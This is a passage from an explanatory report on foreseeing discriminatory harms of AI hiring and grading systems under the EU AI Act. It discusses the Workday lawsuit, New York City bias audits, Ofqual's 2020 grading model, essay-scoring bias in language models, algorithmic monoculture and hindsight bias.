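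In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that a hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

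In November, Workday argued that there was no evidence that its AI features had scored, ranked or screened most of the 15,000 people. A provider can settle such questions by logging which version of its tool, if any, scored each application. Workday also said that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert could not analyse age. Without ages, a provider cannot show that its tool treats older applicants fairly either.

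Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a lawsuit have mostly had their job applications fail, so their experiences are weak evidence of the feature's effect. A provider could learn more by comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants before and after each employer switched the feature on.

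### A short catalogue for the warehouse tool

The provider could now enter these harms in its catalogue:

| Possible harm and cause | Measure | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Sex:** women rank lower because women in the training data left sooner, or because of words typical of their CVs | Share of women and men in the top 30 for each vacancy, and the change in score when only such words change | Amazon's tool, and the gaps in both directions that Gao and colleagues found |
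| **Ethnicity:** languages, clubs or foreign qualifications act as proxies for ethnic origin | Share of each group in the top 30, and the change in score when only the proxy changes | Weichselbaumer's applications in Germany, and the tests by Wilson and Caliskan |
| **Age:** graduation years and long work histories lower the score | Share of each age band in the top 30, with and without dates on the CV | Neumark and colleagues' applications, and the age claim against Workday |
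| **Disability:** a CV that mentions a disability organisation or award gets a lower score | Change in rank when the provider adds the item to an otherwise identical CV | Glazko and colleagues' trials with GPT-4 |
| **Career gaps:** time away from work counts as a sign that someone will leave | Share of suitable applicants who miss the top 30, separately for illness, childcare and unemployment | Weisshaar's experiment, and the disability claim against Workday |

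The last measure requires the provider to know which applicants were suitable. For rejected applicants, the provider can ask experienced recruiters to assess a sample of their applications without seeing the scores or the dates of employment.

### Testing the catalogue with guiding questions

A provider can check its catalogue against a list of questions about recruitment tools. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 94 requirements and 488 questions. University researchers wrote them with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

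Here are five of the questions, paraphrased, with possible answers for the warehouse tool:

| Question | Answer | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Which features of a candidate do you assume predict performance? | Unbroken employment and availability for shifts | Remove each one in turn and see how the ranking and its accuracy change |
| Could your idea of a successful past candidate repeat old biases? | Yes, because parents often left when the employer refused to change their shifts | Exclude those departures from the training data, or label them differently |
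| Does the label represent the system's purpose? | Only partly. Someone who did excellent work for ten months and then left counts as a failure | Ask employers whether they want people who stay or people who work well |
| Do you treat similar qualifications from different countries as equivalent? | No. The tool recognises German forklift certificates but not Polish ones | Add a table of equivalent certificates and repeat the test |
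| How does the design discourage people from relying too heavily on the output? | It does not. Recruiters see the 30 highest scores first | Show some applications without scores or in random order |

The question about the label is the most valuable here. The provider says the tool helps recruiters decide whom to interview, but the label measures only whether people stay in the job. This mismatch affects everyone the tool ranks.

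Other questions help less. One is which reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights may arise when people use the system as intended. That repeats the legal duty, and a provider that has missed a harm will miss it again when it answers. Answering the questions at 15 minutes each would also take one person about three working weeks.

Punzi and colleagues designed the list for systems that use another company's language model without further training, so its data questions are mostly about test data. The provider of the warehouse tool should ask the same questions about its training data. One question cites the old Article 10(5) on sensitive data instead of Article 4a. The researchers have not yet evaluated the list with users, and they suggest involving affected people in future work.

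A provider that builds on a closed model may be unable to answer some of the questions, because the Act requires the model's supplier to give it only part of the technical documentation that the authorities can see. The provider can still change one detail of a CV at a time and record the effect on the score without access to the model's internals.

### What New York City's audits measure

Under Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

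The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate among the groups. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit.

The median can be a poor substitute for the cut-off that employers use. Suppose 160 men and 40 women apply for a warehouse job. If 82 men and 18 women score above the median, their rates are 51% and 45%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is a reassuring 0.88. But if the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, and 26 are from men and four from women, the rates are 16% and 10%, and the ratio is 0.62.

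The audits also omit age, disability and career gaps, three of the five entries in the catalogue above. They do not check whether suitable people from different groups are equally likely to be selected. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors may also sometimes combine data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them.

Many employers do not publish an audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while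 the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

A European provider can use a New York audit as one piece of evidence on sex and ethnicity. The provider should add the ratio at its customers' real cut-off and test the remaining entries itself.

### What human review can change

A person may make the final decision, as employers often say, but with the warehouse tool that person sees only the top 30 applicants. In the earlier example, six applicants returning from a career break should have been in the top 30, but the tool put only two there. If a fair recruiter then invites a third of the list to interview, fewer than one returner will get an interview on average, instead of two. The recruiter cannot correct this without opening applications from further down.

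Reviewers may also follow a biased recommendation when they could easily reject it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people did too in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not making real hires, so recruiters might take more care, but recruiters also have more applications to read and less time for each.

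Article 14 of the Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override that output. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the system.

A recruiter's involvement does not take the tool out of the high-risk category. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission accepts human involvement only as evidence that a system does a narrow or preparatory task. Under the same guidelines, several systems can count as one, including groups of AI agents that work together on a high-risk purpose. A component that only extracts dates from CVs could be exempt on its own, but probably not if its output is used to calculate the score that determines who gets an interview.

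A provider that lists human review as a safeguard should test whether the review works. It could give 20 recruiters the same ranked list of 200 applications, with several clearly suitable applicants deliberately placed below 30th, and count how many of these applicants the recruiters find. If they find hardly any, the provider should treat the risk as though nobody had reviewed the ranking, and change the tool or how it displays applications.

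## Education: foreseeing unfair grades

The government cancelled England's summer 2020 exams because of the coronavirus pandemic, but universities still needed A level grades, which pupils usually receive at 18, to decide whom to admit. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, therefore designed a statistical model to calculate the grades. A recruiter who distrusts a ranking can read applications from further down the list, but the exam boards had no exam papers to check the calculated grades against. The boards issued the results on 13 August. About 39% of A level grades were lower than the pupils' teachers had proposed, and Ofqual abandoned the model within days.

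The AI Act did not exist in 2020 and does not apply in England. Ofqual's model might not have counted as AI, because its core was a fixed series of calculations that anyone could repeat in a spreadsheet. The case is still useful to AI providers because the model, like the warehouse tool, combined earlier people's records with a ranking and a cut-off, and did harm while working as designed. Ofqual also published each step, so providers can see exactly where an unfair grade came from.

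### What the grades were for

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the technical report published with the results, lists the model's aims. The first was to give students the grades "they would most likely have achieved" in the exams. The education secretary had also directed Ofqual to keep the national distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible.

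In a normal year these two aims rarely conflict. Examiners mark each pupil's work, and the boards then set the grade boundaries so that national results stay fairly stable. Without exam papers, Ofqual could keep results stable only by overruling teachers, and it had no work by the pupils to justify a lower grade.

Ofqual had good reasons to want stable results. If it had accepted the teachers' grades, the share of top grades (A*) would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Most of the teachers it interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so pupils with strict teachers would have lost out.

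But the aim of stability already suggests a harm. If a school's past results largely determine how many top grades it can award, a pupil who is much better than the school's earlier pupils may not get one.

### How the model calculated a grade

For each subject, teachers proposed a grade for every pupil and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. The boards then followed nine steps. Ofqual illustrates them with a school that has 35 pupils taking an A level subject:

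1. **Past results.** Over the previous three years, 6 of the school's 89 pupils in the subject got an A*, or 6.7%.
2. **The national pattern.** The boards sorted pupils across the country into ten bands by their average results at GCSE, the exams pupils take at 16. They then calculated how often each band achieved each A level grade. In the example, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.1% of the bottom band.
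3. **Expected past results.** Given their GCSEs, 5.2% of the school's earlier pupils should have got an A*.
4. **Expected results for 2020.** The 2020 pupils had slightly better GCSEs, so the figure for them was 6.5%.
5. **Missing records.** Some pupils had no GCSE results on file. The boards calculated the share who did, both for the earlier pupils and for those in 2020, and used the lower figure, 89%.
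6. **The school's prediction.** The boards adjusted the past results for the change in GCSEs: 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%.
7. **The ranking.** Since 7.9% of 35 is 2.8, the three pupils whom the teachers ranked highest got an A*.
8. **Marks.** The boards converted each pupil's position into a notional mark, which showed who was closest to the next grade.
9. **National cut-offs.** They set the cut-offs between grades so that national results would match a national prediction.

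The grades proposed by teachers do not appear in any of these steps. In a large class, only the ranking counted.

The same method also produced fails. Some of the school's earlier pupils had failed, so the model predicted that about 3% would fail in 2020, and the pupil ranked 35th was given a U (ungraded). Across England, teachers expected about 0.3% of A level entries to fail, but the model gave fails to 1.8%, or roughly 11,000 more. The model's fail rate was lower than the 2019 rate, but the pupils who failed in 2019 had the chance to sit the exams.

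### A strong pupil at a school with no top grades

Suppose Leila is one of 20 pupils taking chemistry at a school where none of the 60 chemistry pupils in the previous three years got an A*. Her GCSE results put her in the top national band. Her teacher proposes an A* and ranks her first. The rest of her class and all the earlier pupils are in the fifth band, where 0.5% of pupils nationally get an A*.

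Using the national figures in Ofqual's example, the calculation goes like this:

- Expected A*s among earlier pupils: 0.5%
- Expected A*s in Leila's class: (36.1% + 19 × 0.5%) ÷ 20 = 2.3%
- The school's prediction: 0% + (2.3% − 0.5%) = 1.8%

Since 1.8% of 20 pupils is about a third of a pupil, the model rounds down to no A*s for the school, so Leila can get an A at best.

A larger class would not help her. One pupil from the top band adds at most 0.36 of an A* to the school's total, and that total must reach at least 0.5 before anyone gets one. If the other pupils are like those of earlier years, no single pupil at a school without past A*s can get one at this stage, however brilliant she is.

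Suppose one of the 60 earlier pupils had got an A*. The school's prediction would rise to about 3.4%, or 0.69 of a pupil, and Leila would get her A*. Her grade would therefore depend on a stranger's exam result from up to three years earlier.

The last step could still have given Leila an A* in chemistry if the national cut-off had fallen slightly. But the boards set that cut-off to control how many A*s were awarded nationally, and nobody would have considered her case.

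### Why small classes did better

Statistics cannot reliably predict the results of three pupils, so Ofqual made an exception for small groups. The boards calculated the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the previous years' data. This is a type of average that stays closer to the smaller number. If it was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the boards used only the model. In between, they blended the two:

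| Pupils in 2020 | Pupils in the previous three years | Harmonic mean | Weight of the teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 90% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0% |

The exception made statistical sense, but it favoured pupils in small classes because teachers tended to grade generously. In Latin, 72% of schools and colleges had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of A*s and As was almost 20 percentage points above the national prediction. In psychology, where only 8% had groups that small, the share was half a percentage point above the prediction.

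Small classes are more common in fee-paying schools. The share of A*s and As at independent schools rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual notes that results also change by different amounts at different types of school in normal years, so the exception for small classes may not explain the whole difference.

Ofqual had expected some of this. Its simulation suggested that the exception would raise the overall share of A*s and As by about 0.9 percentage points. It considered lowering other pupils' grades to compensate, but reasonably decided that this would be unfair to pupils in large classes. A provider that makes a similar exception should check who benefits from it, for example by counting the exempt pupils in each type of school before releasing grades.

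### What Ofqual checked in advance

Ofqual looked for discrimination before it used the model. It applied the model to 2019, when pupils had taken exams, and compared the predicted results with the real ones. It then checked whether the errors were larger at schools with more girls, ethnic minority pupils, pupils with special educational needs or pupils from poor families. The analysis covered five GCSE subjects and three A levels.

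The effects were small. The largest was in GCSE history, where a 10-point increase in the share of white pupils eligible for free school meals went with predictions that were 1.6 points too high. In its *Equalities analysis* (2020), published in June, Ofqual also examined what would happen if a school's mix of pupils changed from one year to the next.

These tests could show whether schools with many disadvantaged pupils would get worse results than they deserved, but not whether a particular pupil would. If the model wrongly gives Leila an A, her school's results are wrong by one grade in 20, and an opposite error at a similar school cancels it out. The tests also assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils correctly.

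Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, published that December, explains that pupils like Leila, who were very able but attended schools with more average intakes, were a concern throughout the model's development. Before results day, Ofqual's analysts tried to identify these pupils, and flagged 0.4% of entries using earlier exam results and 0.3% using the teachers' grades. If the 0.4% rate held across all 718,276 A level entries, about 2,900 grades would be affected.

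The analysts could not tell which of these grades were wrong. Two pupils might have the same GCSEs, rank and proposed grade, yet only one would have got an A* in the exam. Basing grades on each pupil's own GCSEs would not have solved the problem, because GCSEs predict an individual's A levels only moderately well and the results would have contradicted the teachers' rankings. Ofqual decided to rely on appeals made after the results came out. Whittaker (2020) reported in *Exams 2020* that schools could appeal if they had expected "a very different pattern of grades" from previous years.

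A provider that foresees a harm but cannot identify the people it will affect can still protect them by protecting a larger group. For example, Ofqual could have let the top-ranked pupil in every class keep the teacher's grade. There were 52,736 combinations of school and A level subject, so this would have changed at most about 7% of grades, and probably far fewer. National results would have risen somewhat, and a strong pupil whom the teacher ranked second would still have been at risk. But schools could not have exploited the rule, because they had already submitted their grades in June.

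Outsiders had little chance to suggest such changes. Ofqual had consulted the public on its general approach and published a factsheet about the model. But it said in its July *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it would publish the precise details only on results days.

### Counting grades and counting pupils

Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of A level grades were within one grade of what the teacher had proposed, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade. The model lowered 35.6% of grades by one, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more, and raised only about 2%.

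Most pupils take three A levels, so small reductions in each grade can add up. According to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, 10.3% of candidates lost three or more grades in total. A pupil who lost one grade in each of three subjects would be counted three times in the 96.4%. Providers should therefore measure the total effect on each person as well as the error in each decision.

In the subjects Ofqual compared, the share of A*s and As fell from 23.4% to 22.0% among pupils with special educational needs but no formal statement of them, and rose from 23.9% to 24.8% among pupils without such needs. Ofqual described the drop as very small, and the gap between the groups had also changed between 2018 and 2019, so the change may be ordinary variation.

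Schools Week's *Exams 2020* reports that when the model's grades replaced the teachers' grades, poorer pupils saw a larger drop in A* to C grades than better-off pupils, but a smaller drop in A*s and As. A later study by Ofqual found that the model's grades would have followed the established patterns between groups more closely than the grades pupils eventually received. The model may therefore have treated most groups much as exams do, even though it was unfair to individuals.

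### Ofqual withdraws the grades

On 17 August, four days after the A level results, Ofqual announced that pupils would receive either their teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. The same rule applied to GCSE results on 20 August. Ofqual later apologised for the distress it had caused. It acknowledged that people accept surprising grades in a normal year because those grades result from the pupil's own work, and that the model's grades did not.

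Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that, under the new rule, average grades rose most at schools with lower past results, probably because their pupils had more room to improve.

Shortly after the events in England, the Irish government removed schools' past results from its own grading model. The model lowered about 17% of teachers' grades, and national results rose. A pupil from a high-achieving Dublin school then sued, arguing that leaving out the school's record had lowered his marks, and lost in the High Court in 2021. Removing an input can shift a disadvantage to other people, so a provider should check who is disadvantaged under each version of a model.

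The unfair grades in England followed from the decision to keep national results stable without any exams. A provider could have predicted them from the system's purpose alone by asking what happens to a pupil who is unlike those in the records. Ofqual did ask this, but most of its tests measured schools and groups. It could have measured the harm to individuals by taking the 2019 pupils who got a better grade than anyone at their school in the previous three years and counting how many the model would have marked down. Ofqual might not have been able to correct every grade, but it would have known roughly how many pupils like these would be marked down.

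### Which grading tools the Act covers

Most grading systems have what Ofqual lacked, a piece of work to mark. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission distinguishes between summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, and formative evaluation, which helps someone learn. It would treat only systems that contribute to summative evaluation as high-risk under point 3(b) of Annex III. Its examples include the following:

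| Tool | High-risk under point 3(b)? |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests and assignments that count towards a final result | Yes |
| Gives pupils feedback, and writes reports that teachers use when deciding grades | Yes |
| Corrects pupils' pronunciation, with no effect on grades | No |
| Adapts learning materials for pupils with dyslexia or autism, with no effect on grades | No |
| Calculates a weighted average of marks that a pupil already has | No, because it performs a narrow procedural task |
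| Flags a teacher whose marking suddenly changes, so that a person can investigate | No, because it only detects patterns in earlier decisions |

A tool can become high-risk without any change to its software. The pronunciation tool becomes high-risk if a school starts to count its scores towards a final grade. A provider that sells to schools should expect this, because teachers who have a term's worth of scores may well want to use them for grading.

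### How software learns to mark essays

Suppose a provider describes its product like this:

> The system proposes a mark from 0 to 20 for history essays by pupils aged 15 to 18 at schools in Ireland. Pupils type their essays in English. The marks count towards the final grade for the year. The teacher sees the proposed mark next to the essay and can change it.

To build such a system, a provider traditionally collects several thousand essays that people have marked. The software measures features of each essay, such as length, vocabulary and number of grammatical errors. It then learns how much weight to give each feature so that its marks come as close as possible to the human ones. A provider that uses a large language model can skip this training and instead give the model the marking criteria and a few examples. In both cases, providers usually test how closely the system's marks agree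 with human marks.

The system does not measure the quality of a historical argument. Length may predict marks because good pupils have more to write, but the system will also give higher marks to a pupil who pads a weak essay. Grammatical errors may predict marks too, but they are more common among pupils who are still learning English. Deducting marks for grammar may be reasonable in an English exam, but it is much harder to justify in history unless the marking criteria require it.

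### Gaps between groups of writers

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American organisation that runs the TOEFL English test and the GRE test for graduate schools, has studied this problem for decades. In *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali (2012) compared human scores on both tests with those from e-rater, ETS's scoring software. The scores were very similar for most groups, with notable exceptions. For example, e-rater tended to score essays from mainland China higher than human markers did.

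On the GRE, ETS used the e-rater software to check a human score, and asked another person to mark the essay if the two scores differed too much. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer recommended investigating whenever a group's average human and machine scores differed by more than 0.10 standard deviations. A provider could adopt this figure as its threshold before it starts testing.

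Language models have not removed the problem of unfair grades. In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays* (2024), Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS asked GPT-4o to score about 13,000 essays by American school pupils on a scale from 1 to 6. Human markers gave an average of 3.7 and GPT-4o gave 2.8. For Asian American pupils, the averages were 4.3 and 3.2. GPT-4o's scores were therefore about 0.9 points lower than the human scores overall, but 1.1 points lower for Asian American pupils.

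A provider could correct the general harshness by adding 0.9 to every score, but Asian American pupils would still be 0.2 points short. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point, that is twice the limit ETS researchers had proposed. Part of the gap could arise because a model rarely gives very high scores, which would lower scores most for the group with the best essays. To check this, the provider should compare essays that received the same human mark.

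A language model's scores may also be affected by signs of a pupil's background in the writing itself, which removing names from essays would not hide. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias in Essay Scoring?*, Kaixun Yang and colleagues (2025) used a collection of more than 25,000 essays and found that GPT-4o could sometimes infer from an essay whether English was the writer's first language. Its scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native.

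Other tests have found that language models grade too generously. For *Can AI grade your essays?*, Kathrin Seßler and colleagues (2025) compared several models' assessments of 20 German school essays with those of 37 teachers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, agreed fairly well with the teachers overall (a correlation of 0.74), but the models tended to give higher scores than the teachers. All of these models are now old and newer ones may be better, but the mixed results are one more reason for a provider to test the version it sells.

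### Human markers disagree too

An automated grader can look unreliable because the human marks it is compared with are unreliable. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics – An update* (2018) estimated how often a candidate receives the grade that a senior examiner's marking would give. The probability was 96% for one mathematics qualification but only 52% for one in English language and literature. Ofqual later cited these figures to defend its 2020 model, which, when tested, matched pupils' real grades about as often.

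An important difference is that another examiner can reread a badly marked essay, whereas in 2020 there was nothing to reread. A provider of an essay grader should therefore keep each essay, its mark and the version of the system that produced the mark, so that someone can mark a disputed essay from scratch.

Human markers can also be biased. For *(Biased) Grading of Students' Performance* (2018), Meike Bonefeld and Oliver Dickhäuser asked about 200 trainee teachers in Germany to mark a dictation. Some believed the pupil was called Max and others Murat. The trainees gave Murat worse grades than Max for the same work.

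A system that learns from marks like these can still pass ETS's test. If markers take half a point off essays in which pupils mention a mosque, and the system does the same, the gap between human and machine marks is zero. The provider can reveal the bias by changing "mosque" to "church" in a few hundred essays and checking whether the marks change. The provider should also have several people independently mark the test essays, with names removed, and use their average as the standard.

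### Pupils with disabilities

The European Commission mentions people with disabilities among the groups that badly designed educational AI systems may discriminate against. None of the essay-scoring studies above measured such discrimination, so a provider has to start from what it knows about how pupils write.

A pupil with dyslexia may spell "parliament" three ways in an excellent essay. A pupil who cannot type may dictate the essay to software that writes "reign" as "rain" and leaves out paragraph breaks. If the marking criteria do not mention spelling or layout, neither pupil should lose marks for these errors. The provider can add typical spelling mistakes to marked essays, or have people dictate them, and compare the system's scores for the original and altered versions.

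These pupils are also easy to miss in the data. If an exam board gives some of them a human scribe or a separate paper, their essays may not be in the provider's training set. If only 30 of 3,000 test essays come from pupils with dyslexia, the average error will hardly change even if the system marks all 30 too low.

### Article 9(9) and people under 18

Article 9(9) requires providers to consider whether a high-risk system, given its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. For a system that marks school essays, the answer is almost certainly yes, because most of the people it assesses are children.

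The provision does not ban any feature or prescribe a test. It tells providers to keep children in mind throughout the risk management process, including when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the history tool, this could change several decisions:

- **Severity.** A low mark at 15 can lead a pupil to drop a subject and lose access to a degree years later. The provider should count those consequences as well as the mark itself.
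- **Complaints.** A 15-year-old is less likely than an adult to challenge an official mark, especially if it comes from a teacher. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that the marks are fair.
- **Information.** The provider can give teachers a short explanation of each mark that a pupil of that age would understand.
- **Testing.** Younger pupils write shorter and simpler essays. The provider should compare errors by year group, and not assume that results from university students apply to schools.

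Sales staff can also bring children within the intended purpose, for example by offering secondary schools a grader designed for evening classes. The provider then has to repeat the analysis for children.

### A catalogue for grading systems

The first two entries apply to systems that calculate grades from past results, and the others to systems that mark written work:

| Possible harm and cause | People affected | Measure | What made it foreseeable |
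|---|---|---|---|
| A school's past results limit the grades its pupils can get | Strong pupils at schools with few top grades | Share of pupils who beat their school's past best in an earlier year and whom the model would mark down | Ofqual's work on unusual pupils |
| An exception for small classes lets some pupils keep generous grades | Pupils in large classes, who miss out | Share of exempt pupils, and the average change in grade, for each type of school | Ofqual's simulation of small classes |
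| The system treats signs of a second language as signs of a weak argument | Migrants and others who do not write in their first language | Difference between human and machine marks for essays of equal quality | ETS's studies and the tests of GPT-4o |
| The system copies markers' prejudices | Ethnic and religious minorities | Change in mark when the provider changes only one revealing detail | The experiment with Max and Murat |
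| Spelling, dictation or layout lowers the mark when the criteria do not mention them | Pupils with dyslexia or physical disabilities | Change in mark when the provider adds typical errors to the same essay | The marking criteria, and the arrangements exam boards already make for these pupils |
| A wrong mark goes unchallenged and affects later choices | Children, especially those without help at home | Errors found when examiners re-mark a random sample, compared with errors found through appeals | Article 9(9), and the ages in the purpose statement |

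The random sample in the last entry also tests whether teachers correct the system's mistakes. If teachers often miss them, the provider could hide the proposed mark until the teacher has entered their own, and ask for another opinion when the two marks differ by more than, for example, two points out of 20. Schools may resist this because it takes more of the teacher's time. They could start with the essays closest to a grade boundary, where a small error is most likely to change a pupil's result.

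## Telling foreseeable from unforeseeable harm

Ofqual knew before results day that its model could mark down strong pupils at schools with few top grades. Few harms are so clearly foreseeable. The same harm can seem easy or impossible to foresee, depending on how someone describes it and whether it has already happened.

### What it takes to see a harm

It helps to ask how little the provider would have had to do to discover the harm before release:

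| What would have revealed the harm | Example | Reasonably foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what others had documented | Hiring: a tool marks down parents returning to work, as employers did in Weisshaar's experiment | Yes, and probably a "known" risk |
| Reasoning from the intended purpose | Grading: a school's past results stop its strongest pupil from getting an A* | Yes |
| Testing the system | Lending: a language model approves two groups equally often but suggests higher interest rates for one of them | Yes, if a reasonable provider would have run the test |
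| Watching how people and other systems interact with it | Hiring: several employers use the same model and reject the same people | Sometimes, if the provider knows enough about its customers |
| Knowledge that nobody had yet | Hiring: in early 2023, a tool prefers CVs written by the language model it uses | No, but this can change |

An unforeseeable harm can become foreseeable as new research is published. By late 2025, published research had described the harm in the table's last row. A provider that updates a 2023 tool today therefore cannot reuse its 2023 list of harms.

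Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends as much on how it is described as on the date. Amazon's hiring tool ranked women lower, which was foreseeable from the start, but only testing would have revealed that it rewarded the word "executed". After a harm, the provider benefits from a narrow description and the claimant from a broad one. Courts have faced this problem in accident cases. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy in Edinburgh knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole, and the explosion burned him. The House of Lords found in his favour because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

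That case does not bind anyone who applies the AI Act, but its approach is sensible. A useful description of a harm includes the affected group, what its members lose and the part of the system that could cause the loss, such as a label or a cut-off, but it can leave out the technical details. "The tool may be unfair to someone" is too broad because it would make every harm foreseeable.

Tests can reveal what a model does even if nobody understands how it works. This weakens the argument of some legal scholars, who worry that AI is especially prone to "unknown unknowns" because developers often cannot explain how a model reaches its results. Unknown unknowns are harms that no one could anticipate even after spending heavily on the search, and the real ones are those that nobody has a reason to test for. In early 2023, for example, few people would have thought to check whether a chatbot had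 written a CV.

### When every employer rejects the same people

Suppose five employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, about 1% of the people who apply to all five will get five rejections. If all five use the same model in the same way, 40% will. Each employer sees a 40% rejection rate in both cases, so none of the employers can detect the difference from their own figures.

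Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) called this situation algorithmic monoculture. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises their main result: firms that share an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use their own, less accurate method. This is because firms that share an algorithm all overlook the same good applicants, whereas a firm judging separately may notice one that another has missed.

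*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. The vendor's models then compared their play with that of people already in the job and recommended 58% of applications on average.

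Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If the decisions had been unrelated, about 3% would have got none, given the average rejection rate of 42%. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got none, which is also more than expected by chance. Other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to that expected by chance.

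That comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers made their invented applicants about equally attractive, so the companies had little reason to agree on who was weak. Real applicants differ, and even employers who judge them separately will tend to reject some of the same people. The pymetrics figures show that rejections cluster, but they don't show how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor. They also cover recommendations, not hiring decisions, although an employer with 2,400 applications for a position is unlikely to read the ones its software advises against.

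The vendor's models also did not shut anyone out completely. Bommasani and colleagues ran 939 past applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people do not apply for 495 jobs, and in a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated.

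Scholars disagree about whether clustering is unfair in itself. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that excluding the same people across a whole market is unfair to them even when the algorithm is accurate overall. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a later model of the job market in which a shared algorithm can leave applicants better off on average. Applicants the algorithm rates highly can choose between many offers, but that does not help someone like Behm. If the algorithm marks people down because of a disability, the average outcome does not show whether it discriminates.

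An employer cannot see this harm, but Pymetrics, a vendor with 156 customers, could have detected it. It gave each applicant a unique ID, so it could have counted how many people were rejected by all of its customers' models and compared that with the number expected by chance. It could also have deduced part of the problem from its own design. It kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for every new application, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. A provider in this position should put the harm in its catalogue and consider letting people retake the games sooner.

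The harm is much harder to see when several vendors build competing products on one language model. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proposed that systems with shared components tend to produce more uniform outcomes. A vendor can find out that its competitors use the same model, but it can't see which applicants their products reject, so it can list the harm as unresolved. A supervisory authority could go further by sending the same test CVs to several products.

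### How hindsight changes the judgement

Regulators and courts will often ask whether a harm was foreseeable after it has happened, when the question is hardest to answer fairly. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. People who did not know the result gave the British about a one in three chance of winning, while those told that the British had won put it at well over half. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and they still overestimated how much they would have known.

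Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether this hindsight bias affects judgements about precautions. They told 76 Stanford students about a city with a new drawbridge. An operator could prevent floods by raising the bridge if ice or debris got stuck under it, but employing one each winter would cost $100,000. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth the money only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

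Twenty-five students listened to a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The other 51 heard the same evidence in a trial held after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided.

| Group | Students who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
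|---|---|
| Before the flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with a warning about hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

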